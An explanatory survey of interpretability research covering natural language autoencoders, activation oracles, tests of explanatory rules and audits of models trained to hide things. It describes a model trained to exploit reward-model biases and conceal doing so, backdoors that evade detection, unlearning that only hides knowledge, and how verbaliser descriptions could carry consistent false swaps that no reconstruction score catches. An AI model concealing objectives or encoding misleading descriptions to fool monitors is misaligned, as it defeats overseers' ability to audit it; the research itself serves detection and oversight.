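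One example suggests how false claims can still help. A text gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gave it as Kristopher Ellis, then Scott Gellell, then Tracy Ellzell. All three names are wrong, but each surname contains "ell", as "Grizzell" does, which the reconstructor may be able to use.

The tests for hidden codes are consistent with this. Paraphrasing the descriptions barely affected reconstruction, even late in training, but rewriting them to remove contradictory claims made reconstruction substantially worse. Some of those claims evidently carried information about the activation.

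### Starting from false descriptions

Before the main training, a natural language autoencoder learns from Claude's guesses about what the target is attending to. In 2026, researchers tested how much these guesses matter by training several autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, a fairly small and dated model. For one, they told Claude to identify each text's important features and then write something related but false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude wrote that the craft came from fourteenth-century Portuguese fishing villages.

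Another model then judged the claims in each autoencoder's descriptions of 1,000 new texts. In the table, a claim is plausible if it is true of the text, and FVE is the fraction of variance explained.

| | Normal start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE before the main training | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE after it | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims before | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims after | 7.6% | 0.7% |

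The two autoencoders ended up reconstructing almost equally well, although one made about ten times as many plausible claims as the other. The researchers suggest two reasons, one of which is that a few true words may account for most of the reconstruction quality. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly, and earlier work had found that the paragraph about the last token matters far more for reconstruction than the rest of the description. An autoencoder that started from only those final paragraphs reached an FVE of 0.67.

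The other possible reason is that the false claims follow a pattern. If a verbaliser always wrote "compliment" for an insult and "insult" for a compliment, the reconstructor could learn to swap them back. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* proves that no reconstruction score can detect this. Let V be the verbaliser, R the reconstructor and s any consistent swap of one text for another. If the verbaliser applies the swap and the reconstructor reverses it, then for any activation h

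R(s⁻¹(s(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

The rebuilt activation is exactly the same, but a person who reads the swapped description learns something false. The paraphrase test would probably miss this too. It can detect a code that depends on particular wording, but replacing "compliment" with "praise" would leave the swap in place.

The same study also had results in the method's favour. In another version, every one of Claude's descriptions ended with "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." The sentence disappeared from the autoencoder's descriptions within the first 100 of 780 rounds of training. The researchers then had Claude work a love of Carthage into the descriptions themselves, for instance through metaphors about its merchants. After 200 rounds, only 0.6% of descriptions mentioned the city. An opinion that Claude adds to every description is therefore unlikely to survive training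 and be mistaken for the target's own.

The sentence probably disappeared because it used some of the 150 tokens allowed for each description and didn't help distinguish one activation from another. A true statement could disappear for the same reason. If the comment moderator had a bias that affected all its activations equally, the verbaliser would get no reward for mentioning it.

These figures come from small training runs on one model. The autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 makes far more true claims, but its FVE was 0.61, lower than that of the autoencoder with the false start, so FVE is a poor guide to which descriptions to believe.

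### Identifying without explaining

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that the problem lies in the reconstruction objective. Suppose a description says that an activation responds to apologetic words such as "sorry", then adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The first part identifies the activation, and the second characterises what it does. The reconstructor may use only the first part. If so, deleting the second part, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would leave the score unchanged. If the second part does affect the score, it does so because its words move the rebuilt activation closer to the real one, whether or not the claim is true.

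Some evidence from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues seems to count against this. They deleted claims from descriptions one at a time and found that losing a true claim usually hurt reconstruction more than losing a false one. But losing a related false claim also hurt more than losing an unrelated one. They interpret this to mean that claims help reconstruction by being close to the right topic, and that true claims are the closest on average. All the deleted claims were about the text, and nobody has run this test on claims about what the model is doing or why.

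A stronger objection comes from editing descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude a prompt saying that even numbers would earn a reward. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and converted that edit into an adjustment to the activation, Claude chose odd numbers more often. The characterising words evidently correspond to something that affects behaviour. The paper accepts this but argues that the activation might hold a belief about rewards, a copy of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers, any of which could respond to the edit in the same way.

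The argument is right about what a reconstruction score can prove, and the experiment with the false start comes close to demonstrating it. But the argument does not show that claims about a model's reasons are usually false, because the verbaliser starts out writing ordinary English and many of its words may keep their usual connection to what the target is doing.

The distinction between identifying and characterising is also less clear than the paper suggests. Its main example is the activation for Texas that Claude uses to get from Dallas to Austin. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas, but according to the paper, only the first explains the activation's role. Even that phrase only hints at the role. A real activation would probably also contain something about Dallas, as the paper partly acknowledges, so the first, more informative phrase might score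 higher after all.

The paper's practical advice does not depend on this example. It recommends listing the two kinds of claim separately and treating claims about what an activation does as hypotheses until someone tests them by changing the activation. It also recommends that developers publish the error rate for the claims people can check, as a minimum estimate of the error rate for the rest.

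### Telling a true account from a false one

Someone monitoring a model needs descriptions that rule out some of the competing accounts of what it is doing. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* compares this situation with signalling games, in which a speaker sends a message and a listener acts on it. In training, the verbaliser's listener only has to rebuild one activation, so nothing rewards a description for helping a human monitor choose between those accounts.

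The paper tests this on about 95 real chatbot conversations for each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account and eight false ones that changed one or two facts, such as "trademark" to "copyright". A monitor then ranked the accounts using the autoencoder's description. Its score is the share of false accounts that it ranked below the true one. Since a true account can stand out even without evidence, the paper also measures a floor by giving the monitor evidence from the wrong conversation:

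gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

If the floor is 0.60 and the monitor scores 0.65, the gain is about 12%. When a language model read the autoencoder's descriptions to pick out the true account, its gain was about 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. When it read the conversation, its gain was 92% to 100%. The descriptions were much more useful for working out which conversation an account came from, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen. An activation oracle's answers were little more useful than the descriptions for picking out the true account, with a gain of 19%.

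The verbaliser and the reconstructor may share a private code. To test this, the paper used each model's reconstructor to compare the accounts with the other model's descriptions. Gemma's reconstructor did no worse than Qwen's on Qwen's descriptions. It did better than Qwen's on Gemma's descriptions, so Gemma's verbaliser and reconstructor may have developed some private conventions, but both sets of descriptions were poor at separating true accounts from false ones.

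A conversation's topic can be learned without an autoencoder, so the paper adds a question that can't be answered from the conversation. The models answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, and the monitor had to judge whether the hint had caused the answer. A linear probe could detect whether it had from the activation. The descriptions never mentioned the hint, and monitors that read them recovered little of this information.

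### Changing the reward

Lek and colleagues found that the usual reward can ignore true information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. A description that correctly narrows this to "left or right" ought to be worth something, but the reconstructor has to give a single guess, and left and right average out to nothing. For activations of length 1, the lowest possible average error is

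2 − 2 × ‖μ(z)‖

where μ(z) is the average of all the activations that could have produced the description z. That average is zero with or without the description, so the error is 2 in both cases and the verbaliser gains nothing.

The proposed alternative, Flow-NLA, mixes the activation with random noise and has the reconstructor recover the original from the noisy version and the description together. For example, if the noisy version lies about halfway between up and right, the description "left or right" is enough to identify the original as right, so the description earns a reward.

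With this reward, the share of unsupported or contradicted claims fell from 84% to 72% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 78% to 61% for Gemma 3 12B and from 81% to 73% for Apertus. The descriptions remained about as useful for answering questions about the text. Most claims were still unsupported or contradicted, which is unsurprising because Flow-NLA does not reward truth directly either.

### What an oracle learns to leave out

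An explainer can also fail to report something it has detected. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five words secret (leaf, moon, wave, flag or book). They then trained oracles on the activations of these copies. One might expect this training to make each oracle a specialist in its own target.

Instead, on the targets that gave hints and had been trained only on the secret-word game, oracles did worst when they had been trained on a target with the same secret. They named the exact word 35% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on a target with a different secret and 94% for an oracle trained on the original Qwen. On a target that kept both "leaf" and "moon" secret, the oracle trained on the "leaf" target gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one.

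A linear probe could still find the missing secret word inside the oracle, but the word became less and less likely as an answer in the later layers. Its probability recovered most when Bersia and Gaintseva removed the oracle's own fine-tuning from layers 18 to 23. A likely cause is that the oracle learned to ignore the secret because it affected the activations throughout training but was never the answer to a training question.

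In this experiment, an oracle trained on the original model worked better than one trained on the model under suspicion, which is a reason to be careful about training on the suspect model. The differences were smaller for targets that refused to discuss the secret, and the experiment covers one model and five words.

### How far to trust an answer

An oracle's answers sound equally confident whether they are right or wrong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) compared ways of attaching a confidence to each answer, using 20 secret words and 6,000 questions for each of four oracles. The three methods in the table are asking the oracle for a confidence from 0 to 100, sampling 20 answers and counting how many agree, and calculating the probability the oracle assigns to each of the 20 candidate words.

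The last three columns give the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Target | Correct, free answer | Correct, from list | Stated number | Agreement | List |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% | 0.52 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 59% | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.92 |
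| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 55% | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

An oracle's stated confidence is not a reliable guide to whether its answer is correct. The oracle for Gemma 2 9B gave "100" almost every time, and the one for Qwen3.6-27B gave higher confidence on average when it was wrong. In one case where the secret was "blue", the Qwen oracle gave 100% for both a correct answer and a wrong one, while agreement among samples was 75% for the correct answer and 10% for the wrong one.

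A good confidence measure should also match how often the answers are right. Stated confidence was off by 56 to 78 percentage points on average, and agreement between samples was off by 6 to 18. Torrielli and colleagues could reduce the error in agreement by adjusting how random the samples were, which required only five words with known answers.

The list also made the answers more accurate. Nearly all the wrong free answers contained none of the 20 words. The oracle wrote "secret", "password" or "yes" instead, often repeating a word from the question. In a third to a half of these cases, it still rated the right word highest of the 20, so it had information that was missing from its free answer.

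An auditor looking for an unknown goal has no list of candidates and no solved examples. Agreement can still show which answers to check first, but it measures only how consistent the oracle is. In the secret-word game, general knowledge doesn't help the oracle guess the word, so its wrong guesses tend to vary between samples. But when asked why the comment moderator rejected an insult, the oracle could give the obvious answer 20 times out of 20 from general knowledge rather than from the activations.

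## What can tests prove about a rule?

Suppose the engineer settles on a rule for the comment moderator, draws a fresh batch of comments and finds that the rule predicts every decision correctly. This result limits how often the rule can be wrong on comments from the same source. It is much weaker evidence about rare comments or next year's comments, and hardly any evidence about why the moderator decides as it does.

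### How many random tests are enough?

Let p be the rule's error rate, the share of all comments on which it mispredicts the moderator. If the engineer draws n comments independently at random, the chance that none of them reveals an error is (1 − p)^n. Now suppose p is at least ε, an error rate the engineer would not accept. Then

(1 − p)^n ≤ (1 − ε)^n ≤ e^(−εn)

The last step holds because 1 − ε is never larger than e^(−ε). The engineer wants a rule this bad to pass with a probability of at most δ, so e^(−εn) must be no larger than δ. Taking logarithms gives

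n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε

For an error rate of 0.1% and 95% confidence, ε is 0.001, δ is 0.05 and n is ln(20)/0.001, or about 3,000 comments. The formula does not include the size of the network, so 3,000 tests are enough for either a tiny classifier or the largest language model. The 95% describes the test rather than the rule, and means that a rule with an error rate of 0.1% or more would fail at least 95% of the time.

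The engineer also has to choose the rule before drawing the comments. If the engineer instead tries k candidate rules on the same comments and keeps one that passes, there are up to k chances for a bad rule to pass by luck, so n has to rise to ln(k/δ)/ε. With 1,000 candidates, that is about 9,900 comments.

The formula applies only to a perfect score, which a loose rule rarely gets. The rule about insults and laughing emojis matched 93 of the last hundred decisions, so its true fidelity could be between about 86% and 97%.

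Rare behaviour is a bigger problem. Suppose the moderator approves any comment that contains a certain odd string of characters, and one comment in a million contains it. The chance that 3,000 random comments all miss this trigger is

(1 − 0.000001)^3,000 = 0.997

or 99.7%. To have a 95% chance of seeing the trigger even once, the engineer would need about 3 million comments. This does not contradict the bound, because a rule that leaves out the trigger is wrong on only one comment in a million. But a spammer who learns the string will put it in every comment.

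Weiss and colleagues' email network scored perfectly on a test of 2,000 strings but still wrongly accepted "25.net". The perfect score implies an error rate of at most about 0.15%, but only on strings like those in the test. Automata learned with L* have the same kind of limited guarantee when tests replace equivalence queries.

### When the inputs change

The bound weights each kind of comment by how common it was during the test. Suppose the moderator approves every insult in Spanish, the rule predicts that it rejects all insults, and Spanish insults make up 0.01% of comments. The rule would have a 74% chance of a perfect score on 3,000 comments. If a new Spanish edition of the site then raises the share of Spanish insults to 5%, the rule will be wrong 500 times as often. In general, if no kind of comment becomes more than k times as common, the error rate can grow at most k-fold, but nobody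 knows k in advance.

Descriptions of a network's parts can fail in the same way. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in the last layer of BERT, an early transformer from Google. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about what a song meant. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and reported an event, and those from novels described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. Anyone who used only one of these datasets would have written a clear rule that failed on the other two.

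Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of the ten sentences that most strongly activated a neuron or a random direction in BERT's activation space. They agreed that there was a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions, though there is no particular reason to expect BERT to use those directions. For sets of randomly chosen sentences, the figure was 14%. Across four datasets, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

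The sentences that most strongly activate a BERT neuron can suggest different patterns in different datasets, which Bolukbasi and colleagues explain mainly by how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences get similar activations, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction, including a single neuron's, tend to resemble one another. Each dataset also occupies its own region of activation space, so the furthest Quora questions have little in common with the furthest sentences from novels. A pattern in the strongest examples is therefore weak evidence of what a neuron detects unless the same pattern appears in other datasets.

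Even a simplified copy built from the network's own internals can fail on new inputs. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained small transformers to predict which type of bracket should close next in sequences with 20 bracket types, nested up to ten deep. The researchers then simplified one attention layer by keeping only the few directions in which its activations varied most.

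With four directions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it, so anyone who had studied the simplified model would have underestimated what the original had learned. Another simplification, which made the layer attend to only one bracket at a time, would have led them to overestimate the original. On sequences nested more deeply than any in training, it did slightly better than the original, which was right about 75% of the time.

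Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps when they tested larger models, which had learned to complete Java code, on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gaps seemed to be larger where the models had to use one feature precisely, as in matching brackets, than where many nearby clues pointed to the answer.

*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) demonstrates one likely cause in a small network that computes an easy feature and a hard one. The network could identify the easy feature perfectly using only the two largest components of its activations, but it needed at least four to do better than chance on the hard feature. A summary that keeps only the rules covering the most cases might lose the harder parts of a target's behaviour in the same way, although neither study tested written rules.

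### Right answers for the wrong reasons

A rule can predict every decision correctly on familiar inputs and still be wrong about what the target uses. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove this with an example in which two inputs, x₁ and x₂, are always equal in the data. The target outputs "yes" when x₂ is at least 0, and the rule offered as an explanation is that it outputs "yes" when x₁ is at least 0. The rule has 100% fidelity on any number of cases drawn from the data, but it uses only x₁, which the target ignores.

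If x₂ is something the target should not use, such as race, the explanation hides the problem. Real inputs are rarely identical, but Lakkaraju and Bastani also show that a misleading explanation can have high fidelity when the permitted inputs are enough to reconstruct the forbidden one. A postcode, for example, can reveal a lot about race.

Lakkaraju and Bastani used data on about 32,000 defendants released on bail in the United States to test how explanations of a model affect people. Law students said that a model for bail decisions should use earlier jail terms and missed court dates, but not race or gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender, but not earlier jail terms or missed court dates. They wrote three explanations of it and showed each of 41 students either the model's actual rules or one of the explanations.

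| What the student saw | Mentions race and gender | Mentions jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Students who would trust the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's actual rules | Yes | No | 100% | 9.1% |
| First explanation | No | No | 97.3% | 70% |
| Second explanation | Yes | Yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Third explanation | No | Yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Each row covers only about ten students, but trust differed greatly between rows while fidelity barely changed. The students had also read a warning that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. Only one of six other students trusted the model when they could ask for different explanations, such as one broken down by race.

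Lakkaraju and Bastani misled people on purpose by preventing their program from mentioning race or gender in its explanations. A program without that restriction could produce the same explanation by accident, because a rule based on a closely correlated input can have about the same fidelity as a rule based on the input the target uses.

A surrogate can also make a model appear to depend on a feature it doesn't use. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) discusses COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores. Race mattered in this model even after accounting for age and criminal history, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS also depended on race in this way. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and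 may not depend on race beyond race's correlation with age and criminal history. For example, if age has a curved effect on the score, a linear model may attribute part of that effect to race.

### Models that are readable from the start

Rudin concludes that for decisions as serious as bail, people should stop explaining opaque models and use readable ones. An explanation with perfect fidelity could replace the original model, and any other explanation must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it gets the model's prediction wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user doesn't know which cases those are. Rudin prefers to call such rules "summaries of predictions".

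Rudin rejects the usual objection that readable models are less accurate, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns. A model with three rules, based only on age and the number of past crimes, predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. A longer form is also more likely to contain errors. If clerks mistype 1% of the entries, 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130).

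Sullivan (2024) replies in *SIDEs* that scientific models have never had to be strictly true. The ideal gas law ignores the size of molecules and the forces between them, but it is still a good explanation of how gases behave. Some simplifications are harmful, though. *SIDEs* gives the example of a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution, in which one simplification attributed too much of the pollution to farms and too little to highways. The modellers later removed that simplification.

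*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) adds that a readable model is a simplification of the world, so it can also be wrong about what causes what. On this view, an imperfect explanation is acceptable if its users know where it differs from the model it explains.

These replies refute the claim that an explanation is worthless unless it is exact. But they depend on someone having found the errors, and the law students could not find them from a fidelity score. Rudin's advice is convincing for bail, where a short list of rules works equally well. It helps less with the comment moderator, whose task doesn't reduce to such a list, and it does not help an auditor who has to examine a model that someone else has already deployed.

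### Changing what the rule mentions

An auditor who can run the target can check its reasons more directly by changing the property that the rule mentions and seeing whether the output changes as the rule predicts. In the example with two equal inputs, one test is enough to refute the explanation. If x₁ is 1 and x₂ is −1, the explanation predicts "yes" but the target outputs "no". With the bail model, the auditor could take real records, change only the race or gender, and count how many decisions flip. The third explanation mentions neither race nor gender, so it predicts that no decisions will flip.

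A causal test needs a control, because almost any edit will change some outputs. Suppose the engineer replaces the insult in 100 rejected comments with a neutral word, and the moderator approves 80 of them. When the engineer instead replaces a different word in each original comment, the moderator approves 10. The difference of 70 percentage points is a better estimate of the insult's effect than the 80%.

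Bazzani and Mossing used a causal test to find when a hint had influenced Qwen3-8B. They gave it 31 multiple-choice questions, with a mark beside the correct answer in the first 30 and beside a wrong answer in the last. If Qwen chose the marked wrong answer but answered correctly without the mark, the mark had influenced it. A judge then had to distinguish these cases from ordinary mistakes by reading a natural language autoencoder's description of an activation. The changes that improved the autoencoder on most other tests did not improve it on this one. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that an activation may contain little information about what the model would have done in other circumstances.

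Descriptions of activations also rarely state a cause that anyone could test. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen and others, 2026), which found that such methods failed to help predict the effect of prompt edits, looked at cases where an edit did change the target's behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions explicitly named the edited feature as the cause in only 0.6% of these cases. They usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour without saying whether the two were connected. The researchers had Claude Fable 5 search overnight for better prompts and settings, and it found none that helped.

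### Editing an explanation

Researchers can also run a causal test by editing a natural language autoencoder's description of an activation, as in the experiment that changed "rabbit" to "mouse". If Δ is the difference between the activations rebuilt from the edited and the original description, they change the target's own activation h to

h + α × ‖h‖ × Δ / ‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the change.

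Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a strong enough change stopped Claude Opus 4.6 from ending the couplet with "rabbit", but the new rhyme appeared only about half the time. Some lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

If the test succeeds, it shows that the direction from "rabbit" to "mouse" affects the ending. It is weaker evidence that Claude had planned the rhyme, because the edited description contains the word "mouse" and the edit may only have made that word more likely.

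The edit from "reward" to "penalty", which made Claude choose odd numbers more often, avoids this problem. The user had asked for an odd number. Claude always gave one when the prompt offered no reward for even numbers, and almost never gave one when the prompt offered that reward. The edit at a single token produced more odd numbers than a random change did. Every answer was still a number, so the edit had not just disrupted the model.

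The edited description did not ask for odd numbers, so Claude must have connected the penalty with its choice. But the edit may work like an extra sentence in the prompt saying that even numbers are penalised. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* gives this as one reason to doubt that the edit reveals a belief. This could be tested by making the same edit in a text written by hand rather than generated from an activation. If the effect were just as large, the original description would have contributed nothing to it.

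In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) ran a more carefully controlled test on Qwen3-1.7B. When this model solves maths problems, it often interrupts itself to check its work in a paragraph that begins "Wait". Vitenko took descriptions of activations just before a new paragraph and replaced their last part, which predicts what comes next, with a prediction of either doubt or a continued solution. The table gives the share of attempts in which the next paragraph started with doubt.

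| Change to the activation | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before a "Wait" paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8% | 96.5% |
| Edit predicting doubt | 35.1% | 96.7% |
| Edit predicting continuation | 6.5% | 74.2% |
| Random change of the same size | 6.5% | 94.1% |

Each edit shifted the model's behaviour in the direction of the edit's meaning, and the random change had very little effect. Vitenko kept the changes small because at higher strengths even the control edits suppressed doubt, which would have made the test useless.

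These edits worked even though the autoencoder was poor at describing this kind of activation. Its reconstruction score (FVE) on reasoning text was only 0.30, and one of its descriptions quoted a sentence that did not exist. So a successful edit does not give us reason to trust the rest of a description. Vitenko also did not test whether the edits needed the original descriptions. A single doubt edit made doubt more likely in the next paragraph, but a direction built from many such edits did not add doubt when Vitenko applied it throughout a solution.

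A failed edit is harder to interpret. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also replaced Claude's activation entirely with the one rebuilt from the "mouse" description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in the older Haiku 3.5, where they used the layer that earlier work had linked to planning. The edit may have failed on Opus because the description was wrong, because the plan was in another layer or spread over several tokens, or because the reconstructor did a poor job. The reward experiment is also fragile. Small changes to the prompt altered how often Opus gave even numbers, and the researchers could not reproduce the result through Anthropic's public interface.

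Researchers disagree about how far to trust such tests. In 2023, Makelov and others argued that changing an activation along a chosen direction can alter the output through a pathway the model does not normally use, which would make a false explanation look correct. They called this an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, replied that even sensible explanations count as illusions under Makelov's definition. They attributed the examples found in practice to the way Makelov's team trained and evaluated its method.

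### Checking every input

The tests so far cover only the inputs that someone runs. A proof could cover every possible input, at least for a rule with an exact definition, by settling whether the rule and the network ever disagree. If the rule can also be written as a network, the two can be combined into one that accepts exactly the inputs on which they disagree. The proof then has to determine whether the combined network accepts any input.

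For transformers in general, no program can always answer this. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) proves that the question is undecidable for a broad class of them when inputs can be of any length. If inputs have a maximum length, a program can in principle try them all, but the problem is then NP-complete. This means that no method is fast on every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. (It is harder still if the complexity is measured against the number of digits in the length limit, since a limit of a million takes only seven digits to write.)

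Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, study a simplified transformer that stores numbers at a fixed precision, as real computers do. Checking whether it accepts any input, or whether two such transformers always agree, is EXPSPACE-complete, which means that the memory needed grows exponentially with the transformer's size in the worst case. This result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption. Checking is this hard because a small transformer can count up to 2^(2^N), where N grows with its size. For N = 10, that number has 309 digits. The shortest input that the transformer accepts can contain about 2^(2^N) symbols, so testing only short inputs can miss it.

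These results are about the worst case. They rule out a checker that works quickly on every transformer, but a real comment moderator will never receive a comment that long, and a particular network may be much easier to check than the hardest one of its size. NN2Rules, for example, produced exact rules for small networks.

Someone could also hide a behaviour deliberately. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, classifiers can have some hidden behaviours that no efficient method can detect, even with as many queries as is feasible.

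A good explanation can make a proof much shorter. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) shows this with small transformers that pick the largest number in a list. For lists of four numbers from 0 to 63, the simplest proof of the model's accuracy is to run it on all 16.8 million possible lists. If the explanation is that the model attends most to the largest number and copies it, a program could instead check how much more attention the larger number gets in each of the 4,096 possible pairs, and assume the worst case for everything else.

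*Evaluating Explanations*, a 2025 paper on how to judge mechanistic explanations, describes the general method. A verifier program takes the network's weights and the explanation, and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach. The guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, because a bad explanation only lowers the guaranteed accuracy. If the network is 99% accurate, an explanation that yields a guarantee of 95% has captured more of how it works than one that yields 40%. The guaranteed accuracy is therefore a score for the explanation that fluent wording cannot raise.

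The 2024 study did this only for transformers with a single attention layer, on a toy task. The main obstacle was the small errors that the explanation leaves out. A proof has to assume that they all add up in the worst way, so the guarantee gets weaker as they accumulate, and a deep network has many more places where they can. A similar proof for the comment moderator would also need an exact definition of an insult.

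## What have these methods found in audits of real models?

Nobody can yet write a proof of this kind for a large language model, so auditors have to judge their tools by what the tools find. The clearest results come from models that researchers trained to hide something, because the researchers know what is hidden.

### A model with a hidden objective

When developers train a chatbot, a separate reward model often scores its answers in place of human raters. If the reward model has a bias, the chatbot can learn to exploit it. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to do this. The researchers first trained it on invented documents about a research paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, which claimed that all reward models share 52 biases. Some were harmless, such as scoring recipes higher if they contained chocolate, but others were harmful, such as scoring answers lower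 if they advised seeing a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave this model to an auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agent could question the model and, depending on the run, search its training data or read its activations with a sparse autoencoder or a natural language autoencoder. To succeed, the agent had to establish in its report that the model had learned about these biases as a documented flaw in reward models, not just notice the chocolate.

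In earlier experiments, agents won with a sparse autoencoder trained on the invented documents but failed with one trained on other text. The successful autoencoder may have helped mainly by letting agents search for the incriminating documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both their autoencoders on general text only. According to Anthropic, agents with the natural language autoencoder and no training data won 12% to 15% of the time. Agents without it won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools.

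In a typical successful audit, the agent asked for a recipe, got one with chocolate, and ran the verbaliser on it. Some of the verbaliser's descriptions labelled the chocolate as a known bias of reward models. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea connecting chocolate with the model's other habits.

A win rate of 12% to 15% still means the agent fails about six times in seven. If ten runs were independent, the chance that the agent named the cause in at least one of them would be about 75%, compared with 26% at a win rate of 3%. But an auditor who doesn't know the answer would have to work out which of the ten reports was right.

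The autoencoder's value also depended on what else the agent could search. Agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately, and the autoencoder didn't help them. It did help agents that could search all the training data, which did worse because they mostly looked in the data from the later stages. Reading activations was most useful when the auditor had no training data or was looking in the wrong part of it.

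The autoencoder linked behaviours to their cause, but it did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. The summary "It does whatever it thinks reward models like" is much shorter than a list of 47 separate rules, and it also covers untested behaviours. However, a simulator would also need the list of supposed biases to predict chocolate in a recipe from this summary.

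The choice of layer would be hard to repeat with an unfamiliar model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read activations from a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. When they used a layer two-thirds of the way through, the descriptions mentioned particular biases but not reward models. The verbaliser had also learned about the Oxford paper, because it started as a copy of the model under audit, as is usual. It may have detected signs of chocolate and recalled the paper, rather than reading the motive from the activation. The answer would still be useful to an auditor who only wants to know what the model has learned, but the possibility of recall makes it weaker evidence of what the model was computing when it wrote the recipe.

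### Secrets and fine-tuning

Anthropic also reports that the activation oracles of Karvonen and colleagues matched or beat the best earlier method on all but one of four auditing tasks. In the exception, researchers had fine-tuned a model to keep a constraint on its answers secret, and auditors did better by prompting the model until it revealed the constraint. Two other tasks also used models fine-tuned to keep a secret, such as the word in the secret-word game. The fourth involved emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model misbehave much more widely.

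For the misalignment task, the researchers gave the oracle the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on the same prompt. The scoring was fairly generous, since an auditor earned 2 points out of 5, which Anthropic calls a good score, for identifying the subject of the fine-tuning. Knowing that a model was fine-tuned on medical advice is a useful lead, but the auditor still doesn't know from this how the model will answer a question about money.

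*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, from October 2026, does the same with a verbaliser. For a given token in a given prompt, it describes

Δ = h_fine-tuned − h_original

where each h is one model's activation at that token. Developers train verbalisers on whole activations, so there was no guarantee that one could make sense of a difference. The researchers checked this with word analogies. If they take the activation for "Paris", subtract the one for "France" and add the one for "Italy", the description ought to mention Rome. Across four open models, the descriptions named the expected word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the word that the researchers had subtracted. The result held up when they kept only the analogies where the added word (here "Italy") never evoked the answer by itself. The rate was then 77% to 82%.

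They then tested 80 models with a secret word, 20 for each of the four original models. Descriptions of the differences named the word for most of these models, and training the verbaliser further on differences improved the results for models it had not seen. The most informative tokens came before the user's prompt, in the fixed text that opens every conversation. An auditor can therefore look for a change without guessing which question would provoke it and before the model has written anything, unlike with a transcript.

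The method was less successful on emergent misalignment. The researchers tried it on versions of Qwen2.5-7B that others had fine-tuned on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or extreme sports. It outperformed a baseline without access to the models' internals, but did not outperform the best existing methods for comparing two models.

Shone and Dunlap compared single neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the originals, and report that this helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also examined publicly released models that other researchers had put through "unlearning" to remove dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A developer who relied on the models' lower test scores would have thought the knowledge was gone.

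### Where the oracles failed

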